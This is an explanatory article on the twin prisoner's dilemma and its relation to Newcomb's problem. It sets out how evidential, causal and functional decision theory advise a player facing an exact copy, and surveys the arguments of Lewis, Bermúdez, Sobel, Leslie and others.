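# The twin prisoner's dilemma and cooperation with correlated copies

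## What is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy?

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how one should choose when outcomes are uncertain. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the twin version, the second player is a copy of the first. The two reason in the same way from the same facts, so they will choose alike, but they sit in separate rooms and neither can affect the other's choice. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s over whether the player should cooperate, and the answer depends on which account of rational choice one accepts.

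### The ordinary game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. In the version in Douglas Hofstadter's (1983) *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, each suspect serves two years if both stay silent and four if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his accomplice serves five. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

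A game is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its four payoffs, whatever story comes with it. Game theorists call these payoffs T, the temptation to defect alone; R, the reward for joint cooperation; P, the punishment for joint defection; and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. In the matrix below, the first letter in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
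|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row defects** | T, S | P, P |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The examples from here on use two sets of payoffs. The first comes from the philosopher David Lewis (1979), whose *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* replaced the jail terms with money. Each player can take a thousand dollars from a transparent box or leave it. If a player leaves it, the other player receives a million dollars. The second is a smaller game with the same structure, in which each player either takes one point or gives the other player two.

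| Row's choice | Column's choice | Row's payoff | Lewis's game | Small game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T | $1,001,000 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | $1,000,000 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | P | $1,000 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | $0 | 0 |

In both games, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by a fixed amount, c, and raises the other player's by a fixed amount, b, whatever the other player does. The cost-benefit ratio c/b is one thousandth in Lewis's game and one half in the small one. The sacrifice is therefore very small relative to the benefit in Lewis's game but fairly large in the small one, and this difference matters a lot when the copies are imperfect.

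The case for defecting is that Row gets more by defecting whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row gets T by defecting and only R by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets P by defecting and only S by cooperating. The difference in both cases is exactly $1,000 in Lewis's game and one point in the small one. An act that gives a player more whatever the other player does *dominates* the alternative, and under the dominance principle, a player should choose it. Row needs to know only Row's own payoffs to use this argument, and needs no opinion about how likely Column is to cooperate or whether Column is rational.

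Column can reason in the same way, so both defect and both receive P, although each would have preferred R. Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. If both cooperate, either player gains by switching to defection, because T exceeds R. If only one cooperates, that player gains by switching, because P exceeds S. If both defect, a player who switches alone gets S instead of P and is worse off.

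### A copy in the other seat

If Column is an exact copy of Row, with the same decision process and the same inputs, the two are certain to choose alike. In an example from the essay *Can you control the past*, the player is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away, and show both systems exactly the same things in simulation, down to the whiteboard and markers in the room. Both systems therefore go through the same reasoning and reach the same decision.

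Two of the four cells then drop out.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R | cannot occur |
| **Player defects** | cannot occur | P |

With only the matching outcomes left, the choice to cooperate looks easy, because in Lewis's game a player who cooperates gets a million dollars and one who defects gets a thousand.

Yet the dominance argument is unchanged. The copy is in another room, and the player cannot causally affect its choice. If the copy leaves its thousand dollars, the player gets a million and can add a thousand by defecting. If the copy takes the money, the player can still get a thousand instead of nothing. Defenders of cooperation reply that each half of this argument compares a possible outcome with an impossible one, since neither T nor S can occur against an exact copy. Defenders of defection accept this but deny that it matters, because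 they think the question is what the player *would* have got by choosing differently while the copy's choice stayed the same. The two sides can agree on every fact of the case, including how much money each kind of player gets.

### What the case assumes

The puzzle depends on several stipulations, and if any of them fails the player may have a perfectly ordinary reason to cooperate.

The players play only one round, so neither can reward cooperation or punish defection later, as they could in a repeated game. They also cannot communicate, so they cannot make promises or threats.

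Neither choice causally affects the other. Lewis points out that this condition can hold whether his prisoners choose simultaneously or one after the other. For example, the copy might have sealed its answer in an envelope a week ago.

Each player knows all this, including that the other is a copy. A player that did not know it was facing a copy would have no reason to treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's, although the two choices would still match.

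Finally, the payoffs already include everything each player cares about. People who first meet the twin case often break this condition without noticing, because it seems natural to wish a copy of oneself well. Suppose a player values each unit the copy receives at some fraction w of a unit of its own. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c but adds w × b through the copy's gain, so it is better whenever w is greater than c/b, whatever the copy does. In the small game, cooperation therefore dominates when w is above one half, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. At w = 0.2 the dilemma survives, because the four payoffs become 3, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6, still in the old order. In Lewis's game the threshold is only one thousandth, so the dilemma disappears if the player values the copy's dollar at even a fifth of a cent of its own money. This is why careful versions of the case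 specify that the player is indifferent to its copies. If the player does care enough, every theory discussed below favours cooperating, and the case cannot help to decide between them.

Concern for reputation, like goodwill, can change a player's payoffs. For a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D, to be played against all nineteen others for small sums of real money. He told them not to contact other players or share their winnings afterwards, and to maximize their own earnings rather than try to beat the others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six, Charles Brenner, explained that he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. His choice may have been quite sensible, but he was weighing his reputation against a few dollars, so his payoffs differed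 from those in the letter's matrix.

### Copies, twins and people who think alike

Writers on this subject use "copy", "twin", "replica" and "clone" more or less interchangeably, which hides large differences in how closely two choices match.

For Lewis, an exact copy is anything that matches the player in whatever bears on the decision. It could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Identical inputs are as important as identical design. If two identical programs were given input from different rooms, or if each used its own coin toss to decide, their choices could differ.

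A near copy has a decision process or inputs that differ somewhat from the player's. Their choices are correlated but may differ, so all four cells of the matrix are possible again, though the two in which they choose differently are less likely than they would be between strangers. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which the player is 80 per cent confident that her partner in crime will do whatever the player does. The matching probability, p, is the probability that the two choose the same act. It is 0.8 in this example and 1 for an exact copy.

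Identical twins are at best near copies. They share their genes and often an upbringing, but not their thoughts when they play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word "replicas" rather than "twins" for the philosophers' case because experimenters have had real twins play the prisoner's dilemma. Those twins cooperated more often than strangers did, but nothing suggests that they did so by reasoning about correlated choices, and affection would explain the result just as well.

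Someone who merely shares the player's outlook is an even less exact copy. Lewis still treats any fellow prisoner as a replica, though usually a poor one. He adds that two people may decide alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same irrationalities. In either case, only their likeness in this decision matters. Two strangers who took the same course in game theory might agree on whether to take the thousand dollars when two friends who share views on music and politics would not.

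### Three theories of choice

In most decisions, an act that is good evidence of a good outcome also helps to cause it. For example, studying for an exam raises a student's chance of passing, and learning that she studied is a reason to expect her to pass. In the copy case, a player's cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but it doesn't cause the copy to do so. Three theories differ on how to handle this case.

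In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on performing it. Cooperating is excellent evidence that the copy also cooperates, and this raises the expected payoff of cooperating under EDT.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence, including the copy's choice. In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a psychological twin is auspicious but not efficacious, because it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so.

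In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, which other agents may also be running. It picks the output that is best given that every instance of the procedure gives the same output. In *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heighn compares the two players to two calculators that both show 4 for 2 + 2, although neither affects the other.

With the payoffs above, followers of EDT and FDT cooperate with an exact copy, though for different reasons. On the standard reading, followers of CDT defect.

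### Where the case came from

The idea that similar players may have a reason to cooperate predates the twin version of the dilemma. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist and game theorist, argued from symmetry in 1966. The two players are in the same position, so the rational choice must be the same for both, and both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The philosopher Robert Nozick based the correlation on heredity in a 1969 paper, which Lewis credits with the prisoner's dilemma between twins. Nozick's example involves two brothers and a gene that inclines its bearer towards the dominant act. Hofstadter brought the symmetry argument to a wide public in 1983. He compared his players to schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 and all get 39, and he called people who reason on that basis "superrational". Rapoport and Hofstadter explain the matching choices by the players'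 shared rationality and Nozick explains them by genes, while the modern case with an exact copy stipulates that the choices match.

Nozick's paper is better known for another puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised. Nozick restated it in 1974 as a guest in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column in *Scientific American*. A Being with an outstanding record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the Being has predicted that the player will take only the second box, and nothing if it has predicted that the player will take both. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses. Taking only the second box almost certainly yields $1 million, and taking both almost certainly yields $1,000. But whatever is in the second box, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking the second alone. Of the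 first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 would have taken only the second box and 37 would have taken both. Lewis chose the same sums for his game to argue that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

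## Is it the same problem as Newcomb's?

Nozick and several later writers had noticed that the two puzzles resemble each other. Lewis went further and argued that, as disagreements about what is rational, they are the same problem and differ only in superficial details. If he is right, someone who takes one box because the million almost always goes with that choice should cooperate with a copy for the same reason.

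### Lewis's reduction

In Lewis's game, as in Newcomb's problem, the player has a thousand dollars to take or leave and a possible million that she cannot influence. The only difference is what the million depends on. Lewis rewrites Newcomb's condition for receiving the million in stages until it matches the one in his game.

| The player gets the million if and only if... | What Lewis has dropped |
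|---|---|
| someone has predicted that she will leave the thousand | nothing yet |
| someone predicts this before, during or after her choice | the timing |
| a process that could support this prediction has the right outcome | the predictor, and the prediction itself |
| a replica of her, in a replica of her situation, leaves its thousand | all predictive processes except simulation |
| the other prisoner leaves his thousand | the need for a specially made or accurate replica |

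The prediction in Newcomb's problem need not come before the choice, for the same reason that it does not matter which prisoner chooses first. All that matters is that the player cannot affect what is in the box. Suppose a psychologist has last year's scan of the player's brain and has heard nothing about her choice. He could fill the box the day after she chooses, and the puzzle would be the same. Wolpert and Benford (2013) later used a formal analysis to show that the paradox is unchanged if the "prediction" follows the choice.

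The predictor, like the timing, is inessential. In Lewis's example, a computer runs some process and, depending on the result, sends a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box. Nobody has to look at the result or think of it as a prediction. The player faces the same decision whether or not anyone else forms a belief about her.

Lewis considers simulation the best example of a predictive process. Someone makes a replica of the player, puts it in the same predicament and sees what it does. The replica's choice is informative about the player's even if nobody observes it. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the prisoner in the next cell. Each prisoner can treat the other as a replica, so the game contains two Newcomb problems.

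The first stages of this argument widen Newcomb's condition, and the later stages, which move to replicas and then to prisoners, pick out a special case of the wider condition. The argument therefore shows that a prisoner's dilemma is a kind of Newcomb problem, but leaves open whether every Newcomb problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

The particular sums do not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replaces the million with m and the thousand with t, which makes the payoffs T = m + t, R = m, P = t and S = 0. These form a prisoner's dilemma whenever m > t > 0. In Newcomb's problem, taking the thousand always adds exactly a thousand, but in many prisoner's dilemmas the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. In Hofstadter's jail-term version, confessing saves two years if the accomplice stays silent and only one if the accomplice confesses too. Badici (2023),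 in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, treats the ranking of the four outcomes as what the two problems share. That seems right, because the dominance argument needs only the ranking.

### How poor a replica can be

A fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica of the player, whereas Newcomb's Being is nearly always right. Lewis answers that the disagreement over which choice is rational arises even without an impressive predictor. He measures reliability by averaging the player's estimates of how likely the prediction is to match her choice if she takes the thousand and if she leaves it. For the amounts of money he uses, and assuming that value is proportional to money, evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices once this average exceeds .5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

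Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, describes a version with a mediocre predictor. An evil genius has given the player a cheque in a sealed envelope and now asks her for £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if the genius predicted that she would pay and for £1,000 if not, and such predictions are right 60 per cent of the time. Her expected total is £599,400 if she pays, after subtracting the payment, and £400,600 if she refuses. But the cheque is already written, so whatever its amount, she ends up £1,000 richer by refusing than by paying. The conflict is the same as in Nozick's version, despite the weaker predictor.

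Lewis admits that some pairs of prisoners fall below even his low standard. They may be too unlike each other, they may both be apt to choose at random, or the thousand may be worth too much compared with the million. In these cases every theory recommends defecting. Badici gives a version in which the opaque box holds $1,100 instead of a million, and there the predictor's reliability must exceed .9545 for the theories to disagree. With a partner who is 80 per cent likely to match the player whichever act she chooses, the theories would disagree in Lewis's game but not in Badici's.

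Lewis says that even such a "non-problem" might count as a version of Newcomb's problem, because it meets his general condition. This fits badly with his opening claim, which was about disagreements between two conceptions of rationality, because the two conceptions agree here. Other philosophers use the name more strictly. According to Gallow, José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT recommend different choices, and James Joyce sets five conditions, which also imply that the recommendations differ. On either definition, a dilemma between two very dissimilar strangers is not a Newcomb problem. Lewis could accept that and change little in his view except the name he gives such cases.

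### Matching for the wrong reason

Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1985 that some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems and some are not. He concentrated on players who are nearly certain that they will choose alike. Badici explains that near-certainty means different things in the two problems. Newcomb's player thinks the million is almost certainly there if she leaves the thousand, and almost certainly not there if she takes it. A prisoner can be nearly certain that both prisoners will choose alike without treating her own choice as almost conclusive evidence of the other's.

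Suppose a prisoner is 99 per cent sure that she will defect and, for reasons that have nothing to do with her, 99 per cent sure that the other prisoner will too. She is then about 98 per cent sure that their choices will match. But if she cooperated, she would still think the other prisoner had only a 1 per cent chance of cooperating. In Lewis's game her expected payoff is $10,000 if she cooperates and $11,000 if she defects, so EDT and CDT both recommend defection.

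Badici accepts that such cases exist but denies that they count against Lewis. For Lewis, a good replica is someone who *reasons* as the player does, and two people can be likely to make the same decision without reasoning alike. Lewis's measure of reliability supports this reply. In the example, a match is 99 per cent likely if the prisoner defects and 1 per cent likely if she cooperates. The average is .5, below the threshold of .5005, so Lewis would put the pair among those for whom the theories agree.

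Sobel's point still matters for any argument from similarity to cooperation. A high probability that the two players' choices match is not enough, because the player also needs a reason to think they would still match if she chose differently. Psychological twins have such a reason, since the same thinking produces both choices, and Sobel himself counted their dilemma as a Newcomb problem.

### Improbable outcomes and impossible ones

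Bermúdez made a more radical objection in 2013, arguing that whatever turns a prisoner's dilemma into a Newcomb problem also stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma. Lewis puts the other prisoner in the place of the predictive process. Bermúdez thought that this works only if the other prisoner is a reliable replica and the player knows it, just as Newcomb's player knows how her million depends on the prediction. But a player who knows this about the other prisoner will be highly confident that they will both choose the same way. She cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and so, Bermúdez concluded, she cannot believe that she is in a prisoner's dilemma.

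Badici replies that Lewis never needed a reliable replica. Bermúdez writes as if the other prisoner's choice had to track a predictive process in the background. Lewis requires only a process whose outcome decides whether the player gets her million and could support a prediction about her. The other prisoner's choice is itself such a process, although it supports only a weak prediction if he is a poor replica.

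A simple case shows that this reply succeeds. Suppose a player thinks she is equally likely to choose either act, and is 60 per cent sure of a match whichever she chooses. Each matching outcome then has a probability of 30 per cent, and each mismatch 20 per cent. She has every reason to take all four outcomes seriously, and with Lewis's payoffs EDT and CDT still disagree. One game can therefore be both a genuine prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem in Bermúdez's strict sense. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also judged Bermúdez's argument unsound and Lewis's position correct. The title is the sentence Lewis uses to introduce his point that replicas differ in kind and reliability.

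Close copies are a harder case, because there the player really is confident of a match. But a mismatch is still possible. If an undecided player is 99 per cent sure that a near copy will match her, she has a half a per cent chance of leaving with $1,001,000 and the same chance of leaving with nothing. These chances are small, but people buy insurance against less likely events.

Bermúdez's argument requires mismatched choices to be impossible, and they are impossible only with an exact copy. Whether the game is then still a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the term is defined. If a prisoner's dilemma is a set of rules that assigns payoffs to pairs of acts, the game still qualifies, because the rules still assign a payoff to a lone defector. If it is a situation in which the player regards all four outcomes as possible, the game does not qualify.

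*The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defends the looser definition. On the usual assumptions about rational players, a one-shot dilemma can only end in joint defection, yet nobody infers that there is no game. Bermúdez could object that game theorists rule out the other three outcomes only after working out what rational players do, whereas a player facing a copy knows before deliberating that two outcomes are impossible.

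Even if he is right about that, the dilemma still resembles Newcomb's problem. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* includes the limiting case of an infallible predictor. Its table marks two cells as impossible, because a player who takes both boxes cannot find the million and one who takes only the opaque box cannot find it empty. These cells correspond to the two outcomes that a perfect copy rules out in the dilemma.

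### Does it matter that the predictor is not a player?

Mark Thomas Walker raised a different objection to Bermúdez in 2014. He said the complaint about missing outcomes depends on the prisoner's dilemma being harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem, which Bermúdez had not shown. Bermúdez answered in 2015 by distinguishing parametric from strategic choice. In a parametric choice, only the agent's own act varies and the environment fixes the rest, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. In a strategic choice, what is rational for each person depends partly on the choices of others, who are also reasoning about what she will do. Bermúdez held that the prisoner's dilemma is strategic and Newcomb's problem parametric, so any attempt to treat them as the same problem must fail. Walker replied the same year that the distinction did not support this conclusion.

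Bermúdez gave several reasons for denying that the predictor is a player. One was that the predictor practically knows what the player will do, while people in a strategic game choose without such knowledge. Badici answers that even a reliable predictor need not have knowledge, and that a much less reliable one is enough for Lewis's argument. Another was that the predictor does not really choose, because the player's act determines what the predictor does. This cannot mean that the player's act *causes* the prediction. If it did, she could cause the million to be there by leaving the thousand, and there would be no puzzle.

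Bermúdez also pointed out that the predictor does not act on preferences among the outcomes. Badici suggests that the predictor prefers true predictions to false ones. That may make the predictor a player in some game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, whereas a predictor who cares only about accuracy is indifferent between correctly predicting one box and correctly predicting two. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, similarly counts only the versions in which the predictor, like the player, would rather have one box taken and predicted than two.

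Lewis does not need the predictor to have preferences, however, because he replaces the predictor with a prisoner, who has ordinary preferences about money. A predictor without preferences shows that some Newcomb problems are not prisoner's dilemmas, which is compatible with Lewis's claim that prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems.

The distinction does reflect a real difference in where the player's probabilities come from. Newcomb's player is told how often the predictor is right. An ordinary prisoner has to estimate how likely the other is to match her, so she must think about his reasoning, which may include his thoughts about hers. A game theorist may say that this reasoning ends with both players certain to defect, which leaves no correlation for EDT to use. That would be a serious problem for the claim that the two theories conflict in every dilemma between rational strangers. It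 does not arise with a copy, because the description of the case specifies the correlation, just as Newcomb's problem specifies the predictor's record.

### Does repetition separate the two?

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, also appeals to the predictor's lack of self-interested preferences, but most of his case concerns repetition. Nozick's Being has a long history of correct predictions, so in Woodward's view Newcomb's problem is the last of a series, while Lewis's prisoners play only once. He adds that real-life dilemmas tend to recur between the same partners, as when two countries repeatedly decide whether to keep their trade barriers, or two competing firms whether to cut their prices. If Newcomb's problem recurred with a predictor slightly better than chance, a player who always left the thousand would end up richer than one who always took it.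 Woodward concludes that Lewis's preference for the dominant act is bad advice in the dilemmas people commonly face.

The predictor's history is not enough to support this argument, because it only shows the player how reliable the predictor is, and she could have learned that in other ways. Leslie (1991) imagines someone who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could at the last moment, and has found the prediction correct every time. Such a record would make anyone confident in the predictor, but it gives him no way to influence what is in the box this time, and he can still find the case for opening both as strong as ever. A player who faces a copy gets the same confidence from knowing how the copy was made.

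The effect on future rounds depends on how the predictor works. If it learns from the player's past choices, leaving the thousand in one round makes a million more likely in later rounds. CDT can then recommend leaving it, just as it can recommend cooperating with a partner who will reciprocate. If the predictions do not respond to earlier choices, the dominance argument applies to each round separately, and taking the thousand adds a thousand every time. Woodward compares the totals of two kinds of player without distinguishing these cases.

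Repetition also changes both problems in the same way. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas*, accepts the link Lewis drew between the two problems and applies standard results about repeated games to Newcomb's problem. He concludes that a player should take both boxes in a single round but only one if the rounds continue indefinitely.

Woodward's criticism does count against the last paragraph of Lewis's paper. Some philosophers had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to teach anything, and Lewis replied that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Many of these dilemmas involve repeated dealings, where cooperation can be in a player's interest for ordinary reasons, so they are poor evidence that one-shot Newcomb problems are common too. Voting may be a better everyday example. Gallow notes that a person who votes gains evidence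 that others like her are voting too, though her own vote is extremely unlikely to change the result.

### Must one give the same answer to both?

Lewis's argument supports treating a Newcomb problem and a prisoner's dilemma alike if they offer the player the same payoffs, her choice is equally good evidence in both, and she cannot affect what the million depends on in either. EDT uses only the payoffs and the conditional probabilities, so it gives the same advice in both. CDT disregards the correlation and recommends taking the thousand in both. A person who takes one box because the million nearly always accompanies that choice, but defects against a copy because she cannot affect what it does, has to explain why causal influence matters in only one of the cases.

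Someone can answer the two problems differently without being inconsistent. She might take one box when the predictor is nearly always right and still defect against a stranger whose choice is barely correlated with hers.

The claim that *every* prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem therefore holds only in Lewis's broad sense of the term. If EDT and CDT must recommend different choices in a Newcomb problem, then dilemmas with too little correlation between the players don't qualify. The twin case does, and Sobel accepted it as a Newcomb problem. Bermúdez objected that a player so sure of a match is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if he is right about the name, her choice has the same structure as the choice someone faces with an infallible predictor.

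The equivalence does not settle which answer is correct. Lewis was sure that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he concluded that one should defect even against a perfect replica. Someone who is more certain that one should cooperate with an exact copy can instead conclude that one should leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem.

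## What do the rival decision theories advise against an exact copy?

The equivalence with Newcomb's problem does not settle what a player should do, so a decision theory is needed to answer that. Against an exact copy, all three theories use the same payoffs and the same facts, but they assign different probabilities to the payoffs.

### The sums

A follower of EDT weights each payoff by the probability of the copy's act *given* her own act. An exact copy is certain to cooperate if she does and certain to defect if she does, so in Lewis's game the expected payoffs are:

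- Cooperate: 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000
- Defect: 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

She cooperates, and would do so in the small game too, where the sums come to 2 and 1.

A follower of CDT also asks how likely the copy is to cooperate, but she uses the same probability, q, for both of her own acts, since neither act affects what the copy does. Cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which simplifies to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

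| Probability that the copy cooperates (q) | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Once this player sees that she is going to defect, she knows the copy will too, so q falls to zero and she correctly expects to leave with $1,000. She still defects, because at q = 0 she thinks cooperating would leave her with nothing.

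*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the paper that sets out FDT, uses Lewis's payoffs in its opening example. The player's model of the situation includes a variable for the output of her decision procedure, and both players' acts depend on it. If she sets the variable to "cooperate", both players cooperate in the model and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. The first is better, so the procedure returns "cooperate". A follower of CDT can also set a variable and trace what depends on it, but she sets the variable for her own physical act, and nothing in the copy's room depends on that.

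### When dominance applies

Under CDT, the difference between defecting and cooperating is $1,000 in every row of the table, and this is the dominance argument in numbers. Both sides agree that dominance reasoning sometimes fails, as it does for a student in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns these values to the outcomes:

| | She will pass | She will fail |
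|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 1 | −8 |
| **Don't study** | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better whether she passes or fails, so it seems to dominate. The argument is bad because studying raises her chance of passing from 20 to 90 per cent, which gives studying an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

Dominance therefore applies only when the columns are independent of the acts, and the two theories define "independent" differently. CDT requires *causal* independence, and the copy's choice meets this requirement. EDT requires *probabilistic* independence, which means that performing an act gives no information about which column is the true one. The copy's choice fails this requirement completely. Each side accuses the other of making the student's mistake or one close to it. The two requirements give the same result for most decisions, so everyday practice gives little guidance about which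 one dominance needs.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Richard Jeffrey added a further test in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it. An act is *ratifiable* if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, performing it has at least as high an expected payoff as performing anything else.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of how a choice can fail such a test. A player may take a red, a green or a transparent box, and a demon who is good at predicting her choices has filled them as follows.

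| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take red** | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| **Take green** | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| **Take transparent** | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she thinks the three predictions are equally likely, red has the highest average payoff, about £103. But deciding on red is evidence that the demon predicted red, in which case green pays more. Deciding on green, in turn, makes transparent look better. She has no reason to change her mind only if she decides on the transparent box.

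Like red, cooperation with a copy is not ratifiable. Suppose the player has decided to cooperate and infers that the copy has too. If performing the act gives her no further information about the copy, carrying out her decision pays $1,000,000, while defecting at the last moment pays $1,001,000. If she has instead decided to defect, she expects the copy to defect, and going through with it pays $1,000 rather than nothing, so defection is ratifiable. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, Jeffrey's procedure similarly yields a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

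The result of Jeffrey's test depends on what happens when someone decides on one act and performs the other. The test assumes that if a player decides to cooperate but defects by mistake, the copy still cooperates. That is reasonable for two people in separate cells, but whatever caused the player's mistake would also cause an exact copy with identical inputs to make it. Defecting after deciding to cooperate would then pay $1,000 instead of a million, so cooperation would pass the test. Defection would fail it, because if a player decided to defect but cooperated by mistake, the copy would do the same and each would get a million. The test therefore supports defection only when the correlation between the players covers their decisions but not their acts.

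### The symmetry argument

The older case for cooperating, Rapoport's argument from symmetry, does not mention probabilities. Lawrence Davis defended a version of it in 1977, and Lewis cites him as someone who thinks it rational to cooperate when the partners are alike enough. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis applied the argument to the one-shot game and claimed that reason prescribes cooperation there "under certain conditions". Such an argument runs roughly as follows.

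1. Both players are rational, they are in the same position, and each knows this.
2. Reason prescribes the same act to both of them.
3. They will therefore both cooperate or both defect.
4. Each does better if both cooperate.
5. So reason prescribes cooperation.

For ordinary rational players, the argument has a gap before its last step. If defection is the rational act, both players will defect, and a player who considers cooperating is considering a mistake. Their shared rationality gives her no reason to believe that the other would make the same mistake. The argument needs their choices to match even when the act is irrational, and rationality can guarantee a match on cooperation only if cooperation is rational, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

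An exact copy closes this gap, because it reproduces the player's errors along with her good reasoning. But the game theorist Ken Binmore's criticism still applies. He says the symmetry argument confuses "we will choose alike" with "my choice fixes yours". Two clocks set to the same time will strike noon together, but stopping one does not stop the other. On this view, step 3 correctly predicts what the players will do, but step 5 treats that prediction as if each player could choose between two joint outcomes.

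In *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, Collins (2022) makes two related objections using two prisoners, Andrea and Bryan. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free. If Andrea has decided to stay silent because she expects Bryan to do the same, she should see that switching to confession would spare her the year in prison. Her decision is therefore unstable, which is roughly Jeffrey's point without the probabilities. Collins also objects that her choice does not necessitate his.

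Both objections have force for Collins's prisoners, who are rational but not exact copies of each other. The objections are weaker when the prisoners are exact copies. Andrea and Bryan then think of switching at the same moment, and if Andrea switches, so does Bryan, and each serves five years instead of one. Switching saves Andrea a year only if Bryan's choice stays the same while hers changes, and a defender of cooperation denies that she is entitled to assume this.

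### Leslie's double and the software twins

Binmore's distinction leaves room to argue that a player's choice can settle her copy's choice without causing it. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. When he pushes against it, he feels flesh. He has met his double, because the universe he imagines is symmetric and deterministic. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double's stone kills another bird on the far side.

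Leslie accepts that he does not cause the second bird's death. When a snake approaches each of them, his own fear makes him run and the double's fear makes the double run. But he can *ensure* that the second bird dies, because if he threw, the double would too. He calls this "quasi-causing". He insists that it is more than having evidence about the double, and that it is as good as causation for guaranteeing that something gets done.

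He then puts himself in a prisoner's dilemma with a computer replica whose screen looks like a mirror. If both confess, he gains a thousand minutes of freedom, and if neither does, he gains a million. He tests the replica by biting his tongue and waving his arms anticlockwise, and it copies him perfectly. He thinks it would be absurd to press "confess" after that.

To explain why the dominance argument is tempting, Leslie replaces the replica with an actor who watches him and tries to imitate him. Leslie's choice now causally influences the actor's, so CDT also recommends not confessing if the actor is good enough. But because the actor might slip, someone who draws the usual four-cell table will still find that confessing looks better in both columns. The table is just as persuasive in this case, where everyone agrees that it misleads, so it cannot justify confessing on its own. The example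 doesn't show that quasi-causation deserves the same treatment as causation, though, and followers of CDT reject that premise. They can point out that the relation runs in both directions, as Leslie himself says. The double ensures Leslie's throw exactly as much as Leslie ensures the double's, which makes the relation look more like a match between two events than a power one has over the other.

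The example of the deterministic AI system and its distant copy, described at the start, supports the same point without a symmetrical universe, since it needs only two runs of one program on identical inputs. Whatever the system writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the copy's, so it would fail to make the two boards differ even if someone offered it ten million dollars to do so. The essay that presents the example concludes that the system controls what its copy does, in the sense that matters for choice.

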